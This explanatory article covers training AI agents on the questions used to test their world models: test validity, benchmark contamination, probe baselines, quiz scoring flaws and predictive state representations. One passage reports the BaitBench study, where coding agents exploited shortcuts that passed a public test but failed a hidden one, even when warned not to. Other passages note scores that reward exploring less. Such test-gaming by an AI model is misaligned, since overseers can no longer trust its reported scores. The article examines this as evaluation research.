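# Training AI agents on the questions used to test their understanding

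## What it means to train an agent on its own test questions

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment and acts in it over many steps, such as a household robot, a program that plays a video game, or a language model that operates a computer. To test what an agent has learned about its environment, researchers ask it questions they already know the answers to and score its replies. Developers can also use those questions for training, either by adjusting the agent until it answers better or by building several agents and keeping the one that scores best. This can raise the score by more than it improves the ability the test is meant to measure, and sometimes without improving that ability at all.

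Suppose an agent explores a small house with a hall, a kitchen, a study and a bedroom. The hall opens onto the kitchen and the study, and the only way into the bedroom is through the study, which has a key in it. Afterwards, a researcher asks the agent where the key is and whether one can walk from the kitchen to the bedroom. It gets both right. Two very different agents could do this. One has something like a floor plan inside it, with three doorways and the key marked in the right place, and reads its answers off the plan. The other has a list of answers to the questions it practised, including these two.

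The two agents give the same answers to the practised questions. Suppose someone then locks the door between the hall and the study. The house has six pairs of rooms, and for four of them the answer to "can one walk from here to there?" changes from yes to no. The agent with the plan changes one fact and gets all four right, while the agent with the list gets each one wrong until someone corrects that entry. *Representation in large language models* (2025) draws the same contrast between a map of Toronto, which can be used to get from any point in the city to any other, and a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, which can't be used to look up 13 × 12.

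*ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is one such test. It puts agents in simulated buildings and asks whether two rooms connect, whether the shortest route between two rooms passes through a third, and whether an object is in a given room. Software computes the right answers from the simulator's floor plan, so the answer key is not open to dispute.

In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that goes looking for a sink, passes a kettle on the way, and must later report which room held the kettle. They ran 200 such trips through simulated houses, with 800 multiple-choice questions. The model steering the robot, used as released with no practice on the benchmark, never reached its target. It moved about a metre on average and usually got stuck, but still answered 45.5% of the questions correctly. The same model scored 45.4% when given no images,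 only the question, the answer options and the name of the room containing the target. Random guessing would have given 33%. With images from a proper tour of the house, the model scored 57.4%, so it achieved about half of its best margin over guessing without seeing anything.

### The terms

A world model here means whatever inside an agent lets it work out the state of its environment and what an action would lead to. In a neural network, it may be a pattern spread over thousands of numbers, and the floor plan in the house example is only a convenient picture of it. A probe question is a question about the environment, with a known answer, used to test what an agent knows.

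Questions are one kind of "world-model test", the wider term for any task chosen because passing it should require a correct world model. Another would be telling the agent to fetch the key when its usual door is locked. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (2026) describes a third, in which an agent explores an unknown building and reports a map. The scorer pairs each object on the map with an object of the same kind that the agent observed in that room. Rooms the agent never entered don't lower its score. The agent reports the map repeatedly, which lets the researchers distinguish an object it never recorded from one it recorded and later forgot. On a separate track, an external program stores the map and drops an entry only if the agent deletes it, which shows what the agent records when it does not have to remember the map.

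"Understanding" here means having a world model good enough to answer and act correctly in cases the agent did not practise. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, but not eccentric. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from a view common among philosophers of knowledge, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, not just knowing facts about it. On this view, that grasp is what lets one cope with new circumstances. The paper separates three kinds of understanding: having the concepts, having a picture of the current state of the world, and having the principles that tie the facts together. The house example mostly concerns the picture of the current state, though an agent that can say what a locked door would change also has some of the principles.

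A working definition of understanding does not resolve the dispute over whether any behaviour could prove that a system understands. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour and replies by looking up the next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness belonged to the people who wrote the list. He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He also quotes Michael Dummett's opposing view that a robot that behaved in all the essential ways like a speaker of a language would have as good a claim as a person to knowing it, whatever its insides were like. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its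 inner process, shows it to be unintelligent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field "deeply divided" on whether language models understand what they read and write.

The dispute matters less in practice than it might seem. Block's machine has an entry for every possible conversation, so no case is new to it. A real agent's list covers only a tiny part of what could happen in its world, so cases it hasn't practised will usually reveal that it is relying on the list. Training the agent on the test questions makes them practised cases, so they can no longer reveal this.

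### When a score measures the ability

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines this causally, saying that a test validly measures an attribute when the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. For the house, this means that the agent's map must exist, and that agents with better maps must score better because their maps are better. One way to check this is to damage the map and see whether the answers get worse. If they stay perfect, something else was producing them. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) points out that machine-learning researchers are better placed than psychologists to run such experiments, since they can directly alter a model's parameters, data or context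 and measure the effect on the score.

Borsboom's definition is all or nothing, but most real scores depend partly on the ability and partly on other things, so it is more useful to treat validity as the degree to which a score depends on the ability. Validity is lower when something other than the skill makes questions easier for some candidates, which psychologists call "construct-irrelevant easiness". *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces the term to the psychologist Samuel Messick, with cheating and test-wiseness as the classic sources. Practice on the test's own questions is another source, at least when it gives the agent a list of answers without a map of the subject.

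Messick and many others instead treat validity as a property of how a score is interpreted. On their view, a test is never valid in itself, but a particular claim based on its scores can have more or less support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats the two accounts as complementary, one about what measurement is and the other about how anyone could justify a claim to have measured something. Training on the questions is a problem under both accounts, because it gives the score a second possible cause and breaks an assumption behind the usual interpretation, that the test set is independent of the test-takers. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) lists this independence among the few validity conditions that language-model researchers know well.

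A test can be a poor measure even before anyone trains on it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half either used a contested definition of what they were meant to measure or didn't define it, and nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Right answers about the house were a decent sign that an agent had a map, as long as having one was the easiest way to get them. Once the answers themselves are rewarded, any easier way of producing them becomes attractive. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) set up this situation with seven AI coding agents, which were told to build predictive models and raise their score on a public test. Each task contained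 a shortcut that worked on the public test and failed on a hidden one. In one task, the same individuals appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a person's earlier values instead of predicting new ones, which is the same kind of shortcut as the list of answers. Across all tasks, AI judges found that the agents' final solutions used such shortcuts in 60.2% of runs, and in 54.0% when the instructions warned against it.

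### What a pass proves, before and after practice

The psychologist Paul Meehl held that a theory earns support from a test only if the test put it in serious danger. Sühr and colleagues apply this to AI: if a system without the trait would probably have passed anyway, the pass is cheap. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on how cheap. Write M for "the agent has a world model of the house". Then

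P(M | pass) = P(pass | M) × P(M) / [P(pass | M) × P(M) + P(pass | not M) × P(not M)]

Suppose a researcher initially sets P(M), the probability that an agent has a world model, at 0.50. Suppose also that 90% of agents with a world model pass the test and 10% of agents without one do. (These figures are invented for illustration.) Among 200 agents, 100 of each kind, 90 with a world model and 10 without one pass. A pass therefore raises the probability of a world model from 0.50 to 90/100, or 0.90.

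If all 200 agents are then trained on the same questions, the pass rates might rise to 95% for agents with a world model and 85% for those without. Now 180 agents pass instead of 100, but only 95 of them have a world model. A pass is therefore almost uninformative, since it raises the probability that an agent has a world model only to 95/180, or 0.53. A failure is also less informative than before, because it lowers that probability to 0.25 rather than 0.10.

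The calculation doesn't show that the trained agents understand less. They may well understand more, because it held the number of agents with a map fixed and training could have increased that number. If practice had given maps to another 40 of the 200, so that 70% now had one, then an agent that passed would have one with probability 0.72. That agent is more likely to have a map than an untrained one about which nothing is known. But 0.70 of the 0.72 comes from the assumption about what training did, and the pass adds 0.02. For a pass to leave the researcher as confident as it did before training, about 89% of the agents would already need to have a map, and the researcher would need some other way of knowing that.

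The most debatable figure is the 85% pass rate after practice for agents without a world model. If practice had raised that rate only from 10% to 20%, a pass would still raise the probability that an agent has a world model to 0.83, and training on the questions would have done little to weaken the test. How much the rate rises depends on how the questions were included in training and how closely the practice resembled the test.

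### How questions get into training

Training pressure is a convenient term for any process that changes or selects an agent according to how well it does on a set of questions. The most direct form adds the questions to the loss, the number that training pushes down:

L = L_task + λL_questions

L_task measures how badly the agent does its ordinary job, such as fetching things, and L_questions measures how badly it answers questions. The weight λ sets how much the answers count in training. They have no influence when λ is zero, and the agent learns mainly to answer questions when λ is large. Each wrong answer slightly changes the agent's internal numbers, including those it uses to remember and act, unless the designers block the change from reaching them. The questions can then be used to examine what the agent has learned without affecting how it remembers or acts.

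Developers can instead reward right answers, as in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries things and repeats what was rewarded. Unlike the loss, a reward shows only that an answer was right, without specifying the correct answer. It can also change the agent's behaviour long before the question is asked. An agent rewarded for knowing where the key is has a reason to open drawers on its tour, which could well improve its world model. But it has just as much reason to adopt any guess that is usually rewarded.

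Test questions can also enter training through generated data. In *MAP*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had strong language models explore text-based environments, write a map of where things were and what could be done with them, and only then carry out a task. The researchers checked these maps against the environment's true state and trained a much smaller model to reproduce them. The maps are not a question set, but they consist largely of facts that would answer probe questions, and a developer could easily turn each fact into a question and answer. Liu and colleagues screened their data for overlap with the benchmarks they later used, which removes copies, but a later question about where an object is would still be of a familiar kind.

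Selection is easier to overlook, because the questions are never used to update the agent's parameters. A training run saves copies of the agent, called checkpoints, at intervals, and the developer tests each one on the questions and keeps the one that scores highest. Part of that highest score is luck on those particular questions, and the luck grows with the number of checkpoints compared. One BaitBench task isolates this effect. Its labels were set by coin flips, so no honest method could beat 50% except by chance, but an agent could still raise its score on the public test by resubmitting repeatedly and keeping whatever scored higher. None of that gain could carry over to the hidden test.

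Finally, developers can use what they know about the test when they build the agent. A team that knows the test will be about doorways may train the agent in houses with more doorways, give it a memory with a slot for each room, or drop a design that did badly last time. A search for copied text would find nothing, because no test question appears in any data set. This route is probably the hardest to close, since most benchmarks are public and people read them. It is also the most likely to do some good, because an agent built to cope with doorways may really cope with them better.

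### How close the practice comes to the test

An agent can be "trained on the questions" in very different senses. In the most literal sense, it practises the exact test items, such as a particular question about a particular house. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates this with two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning and the other with the answer key. Rewording the questions makes little difference. The paper cites an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a fairly small language model to the level of GPT-4, while filters that look for copied text missed the overlap. If the house never changes, an agent that has practised "where is the key?" does have a true belief about the key, but that may be all it has learned.

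When an agent practises on the same question templates, the form of the question stays the same but the house changes. The answer to "Where is the [object]?" is now different each time, so memorising a list of answers doesn't help, but the agent can still learn that keys tend to be near front doors. Angulo and colleagues describe a parallel in mathematics, where models that do well on newly written word problems often fail when someone renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.

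An even looser form is practice on the same type of task, such as multiple-choice questions about layout after a tour, without any of the test's own templates. The amount of practice matters. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain style with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may still need to reason to answer the next question, while the second can rely on something closer to muscle memory.

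The loosest form is practice on the same subject, where the agent lives in houses, fetches keys and walks into locked doors without being asked any questions. Most people would call this education, and of all the forms, it is the one where a higher score most likely reflects a better world model. But practice can still expose an agent to the material a test was built from. Angulo and colleagues describe a private medical test whose questions never leaked but were written from published case reports already in the models' training data. The equivalent for the house would be an agent that had come across the architect's drawings.

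How closely training may resemble the test depends on what the developer wants to claim. Angulo and colleagues hold that earlier access becomes contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the claimed ability. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, similarly argues that one result may strongly support a claim about further questions from the same template and barely support one about open-ended work. A developer who claims only that an agent can find keys in houses from a certain generator can fairly train on that generator's templates and test on fresh houses. If the claim is that the agent forms a map of wherever it goes, the same training makes the score weaker evidence. Keeping the test questions private does not remove the problem, because it prevents practice only on the questions themselves, and the agent may still have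 trained on similar ones.

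## Questions that read an agent without changing it

Questions can measure an agent without training it if designers block the corrections for wrong answers from reaching the agent. *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that used this method. It also reports a version in which the corrections did reach the agent, so the results show the same questions used to measure an agent and to train one.

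### How the design works

The agents lived in a simulated L-shaped room. At the start of each episode, the simulator filled the room with 2 to 20 objects, drawn from 50 kinds (such as chairs, teddies and buses) and 10 colours. An agent saw the room through a small first-person image and had 30 seconds, or 900 steps, to move around. It earned a point whenever it reached an object it hadn't yet visited, and once it had visited them all, it could earn the points again. Every object was worth the same, so the reward gave the agent no reason to remember what each one was.

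As the agent moves, it updates a memory of several hundred numbers, called its hidden state (h), and uses h to choose its actions. The plain agent trained only on the exploration reward. Two others also trained to predict what they would see up to 16 steps ahead, given h and the actions they were about to take. The SimCore agent had to generate the future image, while the CPC (contrastive predictive coding) agent only had to tell the real future image from images taken at other moments.

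A separate answering network receives a copy of h and a question, such as "What shape is the red object?", and produces a one-word answer. It is trained on correct answers from the simulator. Das and colleagues scored the answer at the end of the episode, when the red object might be long out of view, so the network often had to rely on what the agent remembered.

Call the agent's parameters θ. The error on the questions, L_questions, depends on θ because h does, and ordinary training would adjust θ according to

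∂L_questions/∂θ = ∂L_questions/∂h × ∂h/∂θ

A stop-gradient passes h forward unchanged but treats it as a constant during backpropagation, so the last factor counts as zero. The answering network still learns from the questions, but only the agent's other training changes the agent. This is equivalent to setting λ to zero for the agent only in the combined loss L_task + λL_questions.

The stop-gradient doesn't prevent developers from selecting agents by their answers. Das and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the false images for the CPC agent and reported the best results. They also hope that question-answering will guide the design of better predictive training. A team that used it this way would let the questions shape its agents, though much more slowly than a training loss would.

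### What the answers showed

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Question only" is a baseline that receives blank images, and "unblocked" is the agent trained without the stop-gradient.

| Question | Question only | Plain agent | SimCore | Unblocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the [colour] object? | 4 | 4 | 72 | 96 |
| What colour is the [shape]? | 10 | 10 | 81 | 81 |
| Is there a [shape]? | 63 | 54 | 72 | 60 |
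| How many [shape] are there? | 24 | 34 | 39 | 45 |
| How many [colour] objects are there? | 24 | 38 | 57 | 57 |
| Are there as many of these as of those? (two types) | 49, 70 | 53, 70 | 56, 73 | 51, 76 |
| What is the [colour] object near the [shape]? | 4 | 4 | 30 | 41 |
| What colour is the [shape] near the [shape]? | 9 | 9 | 59 | 72 |
| Overall | 29 | 31 | 60 | 63 |

The plain agent explored well and typically reached every object more than once, yet the answering network was hardly more accurate with this agent's memory than with blank images. Overall accuracy was 32% with the CPC agent and 60% with SimCore, even though no question influenced SimCore. SimCore apparently did better because an agent that must redraw a scene it has left needs to remember what was there.

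A low score doesn't prove that the agent's memory lacked the information. Das and colleagues trained another network to reconstruct a top-down map of the room from an agent's memory, and it did better with the CPC agent's memory than with the plain agent's. The CPC agent's memory held some information about the layout that the answering network failed to turn into answers.

The overall figures also don't show how little some questions measure. On one comparison type, the baseline scored 70% and SimCore 73%, with a margin of about three points either way, so that type provides almost no evidence about SimCore's memory. Nearly all of the evidence comes from questions such as "what shape", where the score with blank images was 4%.

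### What the unblocked agent's score still measures

Das and colleagues call the unblocked agent an "oracle" and treat its accuracy as an upper bound on what an agent could achieve on these questions. On "is there a" questions, it scored 12 points below SimCore and no better than the baseline, so its accuracy isn't a strict upper bound. They suggest that the agent had to make trade-offs among the different question types and the exploration reward.

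The agent's 96% on "what shape" is still good evidence that it knows the shape of an object in the current room, and training on the questions doesn't weaken that evidence. The simulator refilled the room each time, so memorised answers would have been useless. To name the shape of the green object, the agent must have seen that object during the episode and remembered its shape until the end.

SimCore's 72% shows that exploring and predicting images are enough to make an agent remember many shapes. The unblocked agent's score can't show this, because training on the questions also pushed that agent to remember shapes. Its score is also a poor guide to facts that nobody asked about. An agent could do well on "what shape" by storing a table of ten colours with a shape beside each, without recording where the objects stand. To find out whether it had recorded their positions, a researcher would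 need types of question that its training left out.

Training on the questions added 24 points on shape and 13 on the colour of a neighbouring object, but nothing on colour or on counting objects of a given colour. So at least in this room, learning to predict images had already produced most of what direct training on the answers could.

### The agent or the answering network

SimCore's 60% result depends on both the agent and a separate network that answers the questions. The answering network was trained on a large number of questions, so some of what looks like the agent's knowledge could come from that network.

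A question-only baseline measures how much of an agent's score can come from the questions alone. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) examined a benchmark in which an agent must walk through a simulated house to answer questions such as "What color is the car?" A method that never saw a house, and gave the most common training answer to the same or the most similar question, scored 48.45%. The best navigating agent scored 53.58% when it started ten steps from its target but only 44.32% when it started fifty steps away. All but 6 of the 933 test questions had also appeared in the training set, and the answers were unevenly distributed.

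One remedy is to balance the answers to each question separately. *Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* (Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, 2025) pairs every question with two Minecraft environments in which the right answers differ. A guesser that sees only the question can't tell the two environments apart, so if it always gives the same answer, it is right in one and wrong in the other. The language model GPT-4o scored 50.7% without images, which is about chance, and 82.7% with screenshots from a human player's tour. For the house with the key, this would mean asking "is the key in the study?" once with the key there and once with it in the kitchen.

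The baseline misses some leaks. Garg and colleagues found questions whose answers often matched the number of images supplied with them. But when the room is random and the answering network gets information about it only through the agent's memory, h, any accuracy beyond what the question alone allows must come from that memory.

It is harder to tell how much the answering network worked out for itself from the memory it received. If an agent's memory were a perfect video of its tour, a powerful enough network could learn to recognise the chairs and tables, count them and compare the totals. The pair would then pass every test, even though the agent had understood nothing. Das and colleagues tested for this by varying how many steps of computation the answering network could take. SimCore's accuracy rose between 1 step and 12 and fell beyond that, while the plain agent's stayed at chance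 throughout. The comparison between the agents is therefore still valid, but the 60% figure depends partly on the choice of 12 steps.

Das and colleagues also withheld certain combinations of colour and shape from the answering network's training. For instance, the network might train on questions about blue cars and green tables, then be tested in a room where the blue object is a table. If it had merely memorised a separate pattern for each pairing, it would fail. With SimCore's memory, it scored well above chance on the withheld pairings, though somewhat below its score on the practised ones. This is direct evidence that the answering network had learned to handle colour and shape separately. They call it circumstantial evidence that the agent's memory also separates them, which seems right.

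Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a more general check in language research. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, they studied small networks trained to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that represents each word of a sentence as a list of numbers. They pointed out that if a representation preserves all of its input, a sufficiently flexible reader with enough training data can learn any task from it. To measure this flexibility, they invented control tasks, which give each word in the vocabulary a random but fixed part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. Knowing grammar doesn't help with such labels, so the reader can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

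A reader with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random ones. A simple linear reader scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores "selectivity". It was 4.5 points for the first reader and 26.0 for the linear one. The two readers did about equally well on the real task, but the more flexible one could have managed much of it by memorising words, so its 97% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy.

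They also tested the linear reader on an untrained network with random weights, placed on top of ELMo's basic word vectors. The reader's accuracy was 96.3% with this network and 96.6% with ELMo's own second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. This suggests that the reader relied more on recognising individual words when it used the untrained network, so the similar accuracy doesn't mean that ELMo's second layer had learned almost nothing about grammar.

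Control tasks don't always work well for agents. Giving each of the 50 shapes in Das and colleagues' room a random new name would make "what shape" no harder, since the names are already arbitrary. Comparison questions suit the method better. A researcher could assign a random yes or no to every pair of counts (three tables and five chairs, say) and train the answering network on those labels. If the network learned them as easily as the true answers to "are there as many tables as chairs?", it could well be doing the comparison itself and getting only the counts from the agent.

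Other researchers have disputed the method even for language. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is unlike real language, because "love" would always have to be a noun or always a verb, and the ideal solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one reader scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones, making it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence pointed to the opposite conclusion. Low selectivity is probably best taken as a warning that the reader could have learned the task by itself. Recent research on world models uses a simpler, related check. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) trains a network on randomly shuffled values of physical quantities and uses its error as a baseline for the readers of every model.

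When the reader is a large language model, it is harder to tell whose knowledge its answers reflect, because it brings its own. Das and colleagues' answering network started with none. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested methods that feed one model's internal activations to another, which then answers questions about them. On a standard set of factual questions, the best such method averaged 64% with Llama 3, the same as when that model read only the original text.

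The researchers then trained a model on biographies of invented people, including their tastes, and asked a second model to read those facts from the first model's activations. It got none right. Next they reversed the arrangement, training only the second model on the biographies. If it had relied only on the first model's activations, it should have scored zero, but it was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, as each attribute had at most ten possible values, but none came from the first model, which hadn't been trained on the biographies.

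*Activation Oracles* (2025), however, reports that language models with more varied training can recover facts that were trained into another model and appear nowhere in its input text. A reader can also miss information that is there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the information an activation contains from what the reader puts into words. The reader's answers therefore need to be checked both on a model known to lack the fact and on one known to have it.

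### Quizzing agents that can speak

Small readers also work on agents built from language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses them to draw a map of a grid from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, marking each square as wall, open floor, agent or goal. Accuracy can depend heavily on when the activations are read. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a reader identified the agent's exact position among 39 squares 34.8% of the time before the agent had written out its reasoning and 13.1% of the time afterwards, compared with about 2.6% by chance. The share of its best guesses that were within one step of the truth fell from 95.5% to 60.8%.

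Researchers can also question such an agent directly. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Task2Quiz, which uses text adventures in which the agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands. Software builds each game, so it has a complete list of facts about the game and can turn each fact into questions. For example, it turns the fact that the apple is in the kitchen into "Where is the apple?" and "Is the apple in the kitchen?" The benchmark has 30 environments, with 3 to 20 rooms each, and 1,967 questions about where things are, which rooms connect and in which direction, which key fits which lock, and whether things are locked or open.

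Before the quiz, the agent attempts a series of tasks, 224 across the whole benchmark. The software picks them so that an agent that completed them all would visit every reachable room and handle every important object. The agent then answers from its record of what happened, without being trained on the questions or anything else in the procedure. There is also no second network to worry about, but the simplest version of the agent can read the entire transcript during the quiz. It may therefore work out the layout only when asked, without having used it while playing.

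An agent can't be expected to know about a room it never entered, so each question has prerequisites, such as having reached the kitchen. The right answer is the fact in question if the agent met them, and "non-answerable" if it didn't. The "non-answerable" option is explicitly included in the instructions.

Liu and colleagues conclude that doing is different from knowing. The comparison between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B, a much weaker player, seems to support this. Both models had their full transcripts, and the figures are percentages.

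| | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 68.75 | 34.38 |
| All questions | 50.23 | 58.55 |
| Location | 62.52 | 63.38 |
| Connections between rooms | 51.66 | 69.87 |
| Direction | 45.68 | 58.90 |
| Keys and locks | 43.53 | 44.30 |
| Locked, open and similar properties | 35.93 | 43.65 |

Qwen3-32B completed half as many tasks but scored eight points higher on the quiz, which at face value suggests greater knowledge.

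### How the quiz scores what an agent never saw

The quiz score is the number of right answers divided by the number of all questions, and a correct "non-answerable" counts as much as a correct fact. Let a be the share of questions for which the agent saw enough to answer, p the share of those it gets right, and r the share of the others that it correctly calls non-answerable. Then

score = a × p + (1 − a) × r

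Exploring further raises a, moving questions from the group scored at r to the group scored at p. This improves the score only if p is larger than r, meaning the agent is better at recalling what it saw than at recognising what it didn't see.

In an invented example, two agents each answer 50% of answerable questions correctly (p = 0.5) and recognize 80% of non-answerable ones (r = 0.8). One explores enough to make 90% of the questions answerable and scores 0.45 + 0.08, or 53%. The other sees enough to make only 30% answerable and scores 0.15 + 0.56, or 71%. The more thorough explorer can state three times as many facts about the house but scores 18 points lower. An agent that never left the hall could reply "non-answerable" to every question about the kitchen, the study and the bedroom and be right each time.

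The scoring can reward an agent for exploring less, and there are signs that it did. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues report that on questions about directions and connections, models often missed the places they needed to see and were then frequently right to answer "non-answerable". Qwen3-32B has its big leads on these two types of question, of 13 and 18 points. It leads by less than one point on location questions, where agents had usually seen what they needed. The pattern was similar when Qwen3-32B used A-MEM, memory software that stores notes in place of the full transcript. It completed only 18.30% of its tasks, the joint lowest figure in the study, but answered 60.29% of the questions correctly, the highest.

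This is an inference, because failing a task is only a rough sign of having explored little. An agent can visit every room and still not find the right key. GPT-5.1 may also be worse at saying when it lacks information, which would be a real weakness. The total doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The two models were also in effect tested on different things, since the correct answers depended on where each had been.

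The main evidence Liu and colleagues give for their claim has the same problem. As the games got harder, the model GLM-4.6 went from completing every task to completing far fewer, while its quiz score stayed roughly level. They took this to mean that the model's knowledge held steady while its performance fell. But if the agent saw a smaller part of the larger games, correct replies of "non-answerable" could have kept its score level even if it knew fewer facts.

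The plain agent in the L-shaped room is better evidence for the claim. It visited every object and earned a high reward, but the questions did not show that it knew the shape of any of them. Garg and colleagues' robot scored above chance on its questions without ever reaching its target, so right answers don't require competent action either. But neither case shows an agent succeeding at a task without knowing a fact the task depends on. The plain agent was rewarded for visiting objects whatever they were, so it never needed to remember their shapes.

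A fairer version of Task2Quiz would report a, p and r separately. The product a × p would give the share of all the questions that the agent answered with a correct fact, and an agent couldn't raise it by staying in the hall. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) goes partway by measuring exploration separately. It gives agents up to 100 steps in an environment with no task, and counts the share of listed important places, objects and states that they discover. It also finds that rewarding agents for completing tasks encourages narrow behaviour at the expense of mapping their surroundings.

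The choice of score would matter even more if a developer used the quiz as a reward. An agent that explores little and isn't trained on the quiz has no particular reason to be good at answering "non-answerable". Training it on the current total score would reward it for getting good at this, and the easiest policy to learn might be to explore only one room and answer "non-answerable" to questions about the rest of the house.

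## How much of a world a set of questions can pin down

An agent can answer some sets of questions perfectly while knowing very little about its world, but it needs something that amounts to a world model to answer others well. The kind of question matters more than the number, and an environment of three rooms is enough to show why.

### Three rooms in a ring

The rooms, A, B and C, form a ring. Walking clockwise leads from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. There is a red light in A, and the rooms are otherwise identical, so an agent in B sees exactly what it would see in C. These are the right answers to four questions, depending on where the agent is:

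| Would you see red... | In A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| now? | yes | no | no |
| after three steps clockwise? | yes | no | no |
| after one step clockwise? | no | no | yes |
| after two steps clockwise? | no | yes | no |

"Do you see red now?" can't separate room B from room C. Asking whether the agent will see red after three steps, or any multiple of three, adds nothing because the agent will be back where it started. A developer could write a hundred such questions, and an agent could get them all right just by looking at the light. Asking about now and about one step ahead separates all three rooms, and the two-step answer then follows from the other two.

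This also works when the agent is unsure where it is. Suppose someone has carried it around with its camera off, and based on its evidence, the probability that it is at A is 0.6, at B 0.3 and at C 0.1. The chance of seeing red now is 0.6, and the chance after one step is 0.1. The chance after two steps must be 1 − 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.3.

An agent could store and update the first two of these numbers without representing rooms. If it takes a step clockwise with the camera still off, its chance of seeing red now becomes the old one-step answer, 0.1, and its one-step answer becomes the old two-step answer, 0.3. If it then turns on the camera and sees no red, the chance of seeing red now drops to 0, and the one-step answer rises to 0.3/(1 − 0.1), or one in three. An agent with a map of the ring would reach the same numbers.

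### Predictions in place of a map

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) turned this idea into a general theory. It describes the state of an environment by predictions of what an agent would observe if it took certain actions. The predictions are about tests, which *Learning Predictive State Representations* (Singh, Littman and colleagues, 2003) defines as sequences of actions and observations. A test succeeds if taking its actions produces all its observations. "Step clockwise, see red" is one test, and "step clockwise, see no red, step clockwise, see red" is another.

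A huge table could have a row for every history (everything the agent has done and seen so far) and a column for every test, with each cell holding the probability that the test would succeed after that history. Many of the columns are redundant because they are weighted sums of others. The number of columns left after removing the redundant ones is the table's rank, and the tests for those columns are called core tests. After any history, the probabilities for the core tests determine the probabilities for all the other tests.

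The ring has rank three, although two questions were enough. The third column can belong to a trivial test that always succeeds, which is the "1" in "1 minus the other two". The hundred questions about multiples of three steps all have the same column, so together they have rank one.

The standard way to model an environment that an agent can't fully see is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which has hidden states and rules for how actions change them. Littman and colleagues proved that the number of predictions needed never exceeds the number of states in the smallest POMDP that describes the environment. A well-chosen set of questions can therefore be small if a POMDP with few states describes the environment.

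If an agent gives the right probabilities for the core tests after every possible history, it has a world model in the sense used here. Its answers contain all the information needed to predict what it will see after any series of actions.

Tests of this kind cover only what the agent can observe. Suppose the ring has six rooms instead of three, labeled A to F, with red lights in A and in D on the opposite side. Every test has the same probability of success in both rings, so no set of tests could reveal how many rooms there are. This matters only if something depends on the difference, such as a reward that the agent receives in A but not in D, with no visible sign of it. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) shows that a state built from predictions of observations can lead to the wrong policy when it only approximates the rewards. The paper's solution is to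 include rewards among the predictions.

### Questions about value

Developers often train an agent's internal model on a narrower type of question, which is how much reward to expect. Grimm and colleagues (2020) studied what such questions can pin down, in work on what they call the value equivalence principle. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and let v be a function that assigns a value to each state. A model of the environment then gives an answer to the question of how well off the agent will be, starting from state s, if it follows π for one step and v gives the worth of wherever it ends up:

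(T_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, γ discounts the future, and p(s′|s,a) is the model's probability that action a leads from s to s′. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same answer for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets.

In the ring, walking clockwise from A always leads to B. Suppose a developer trains a model using only a function that gives A a value of 1 and the other rooms 0. With no immediate reward, the right answer for a clockwise step from A is 0. This forces the model to give A a probability of 0 as the next room, but it can split the rest between B and C in any way. Even a model that is certain the step leads to C would answer correctly. Adding a function that gives B a value of 1 and the others 0 would force the model to give B a probability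 of 1. Adding one that gives A a value of 5 and the others 0 would change nothing. Questions about walking clockwise, however many there are, don't constrain the model's predictions about walking anticlockwise.

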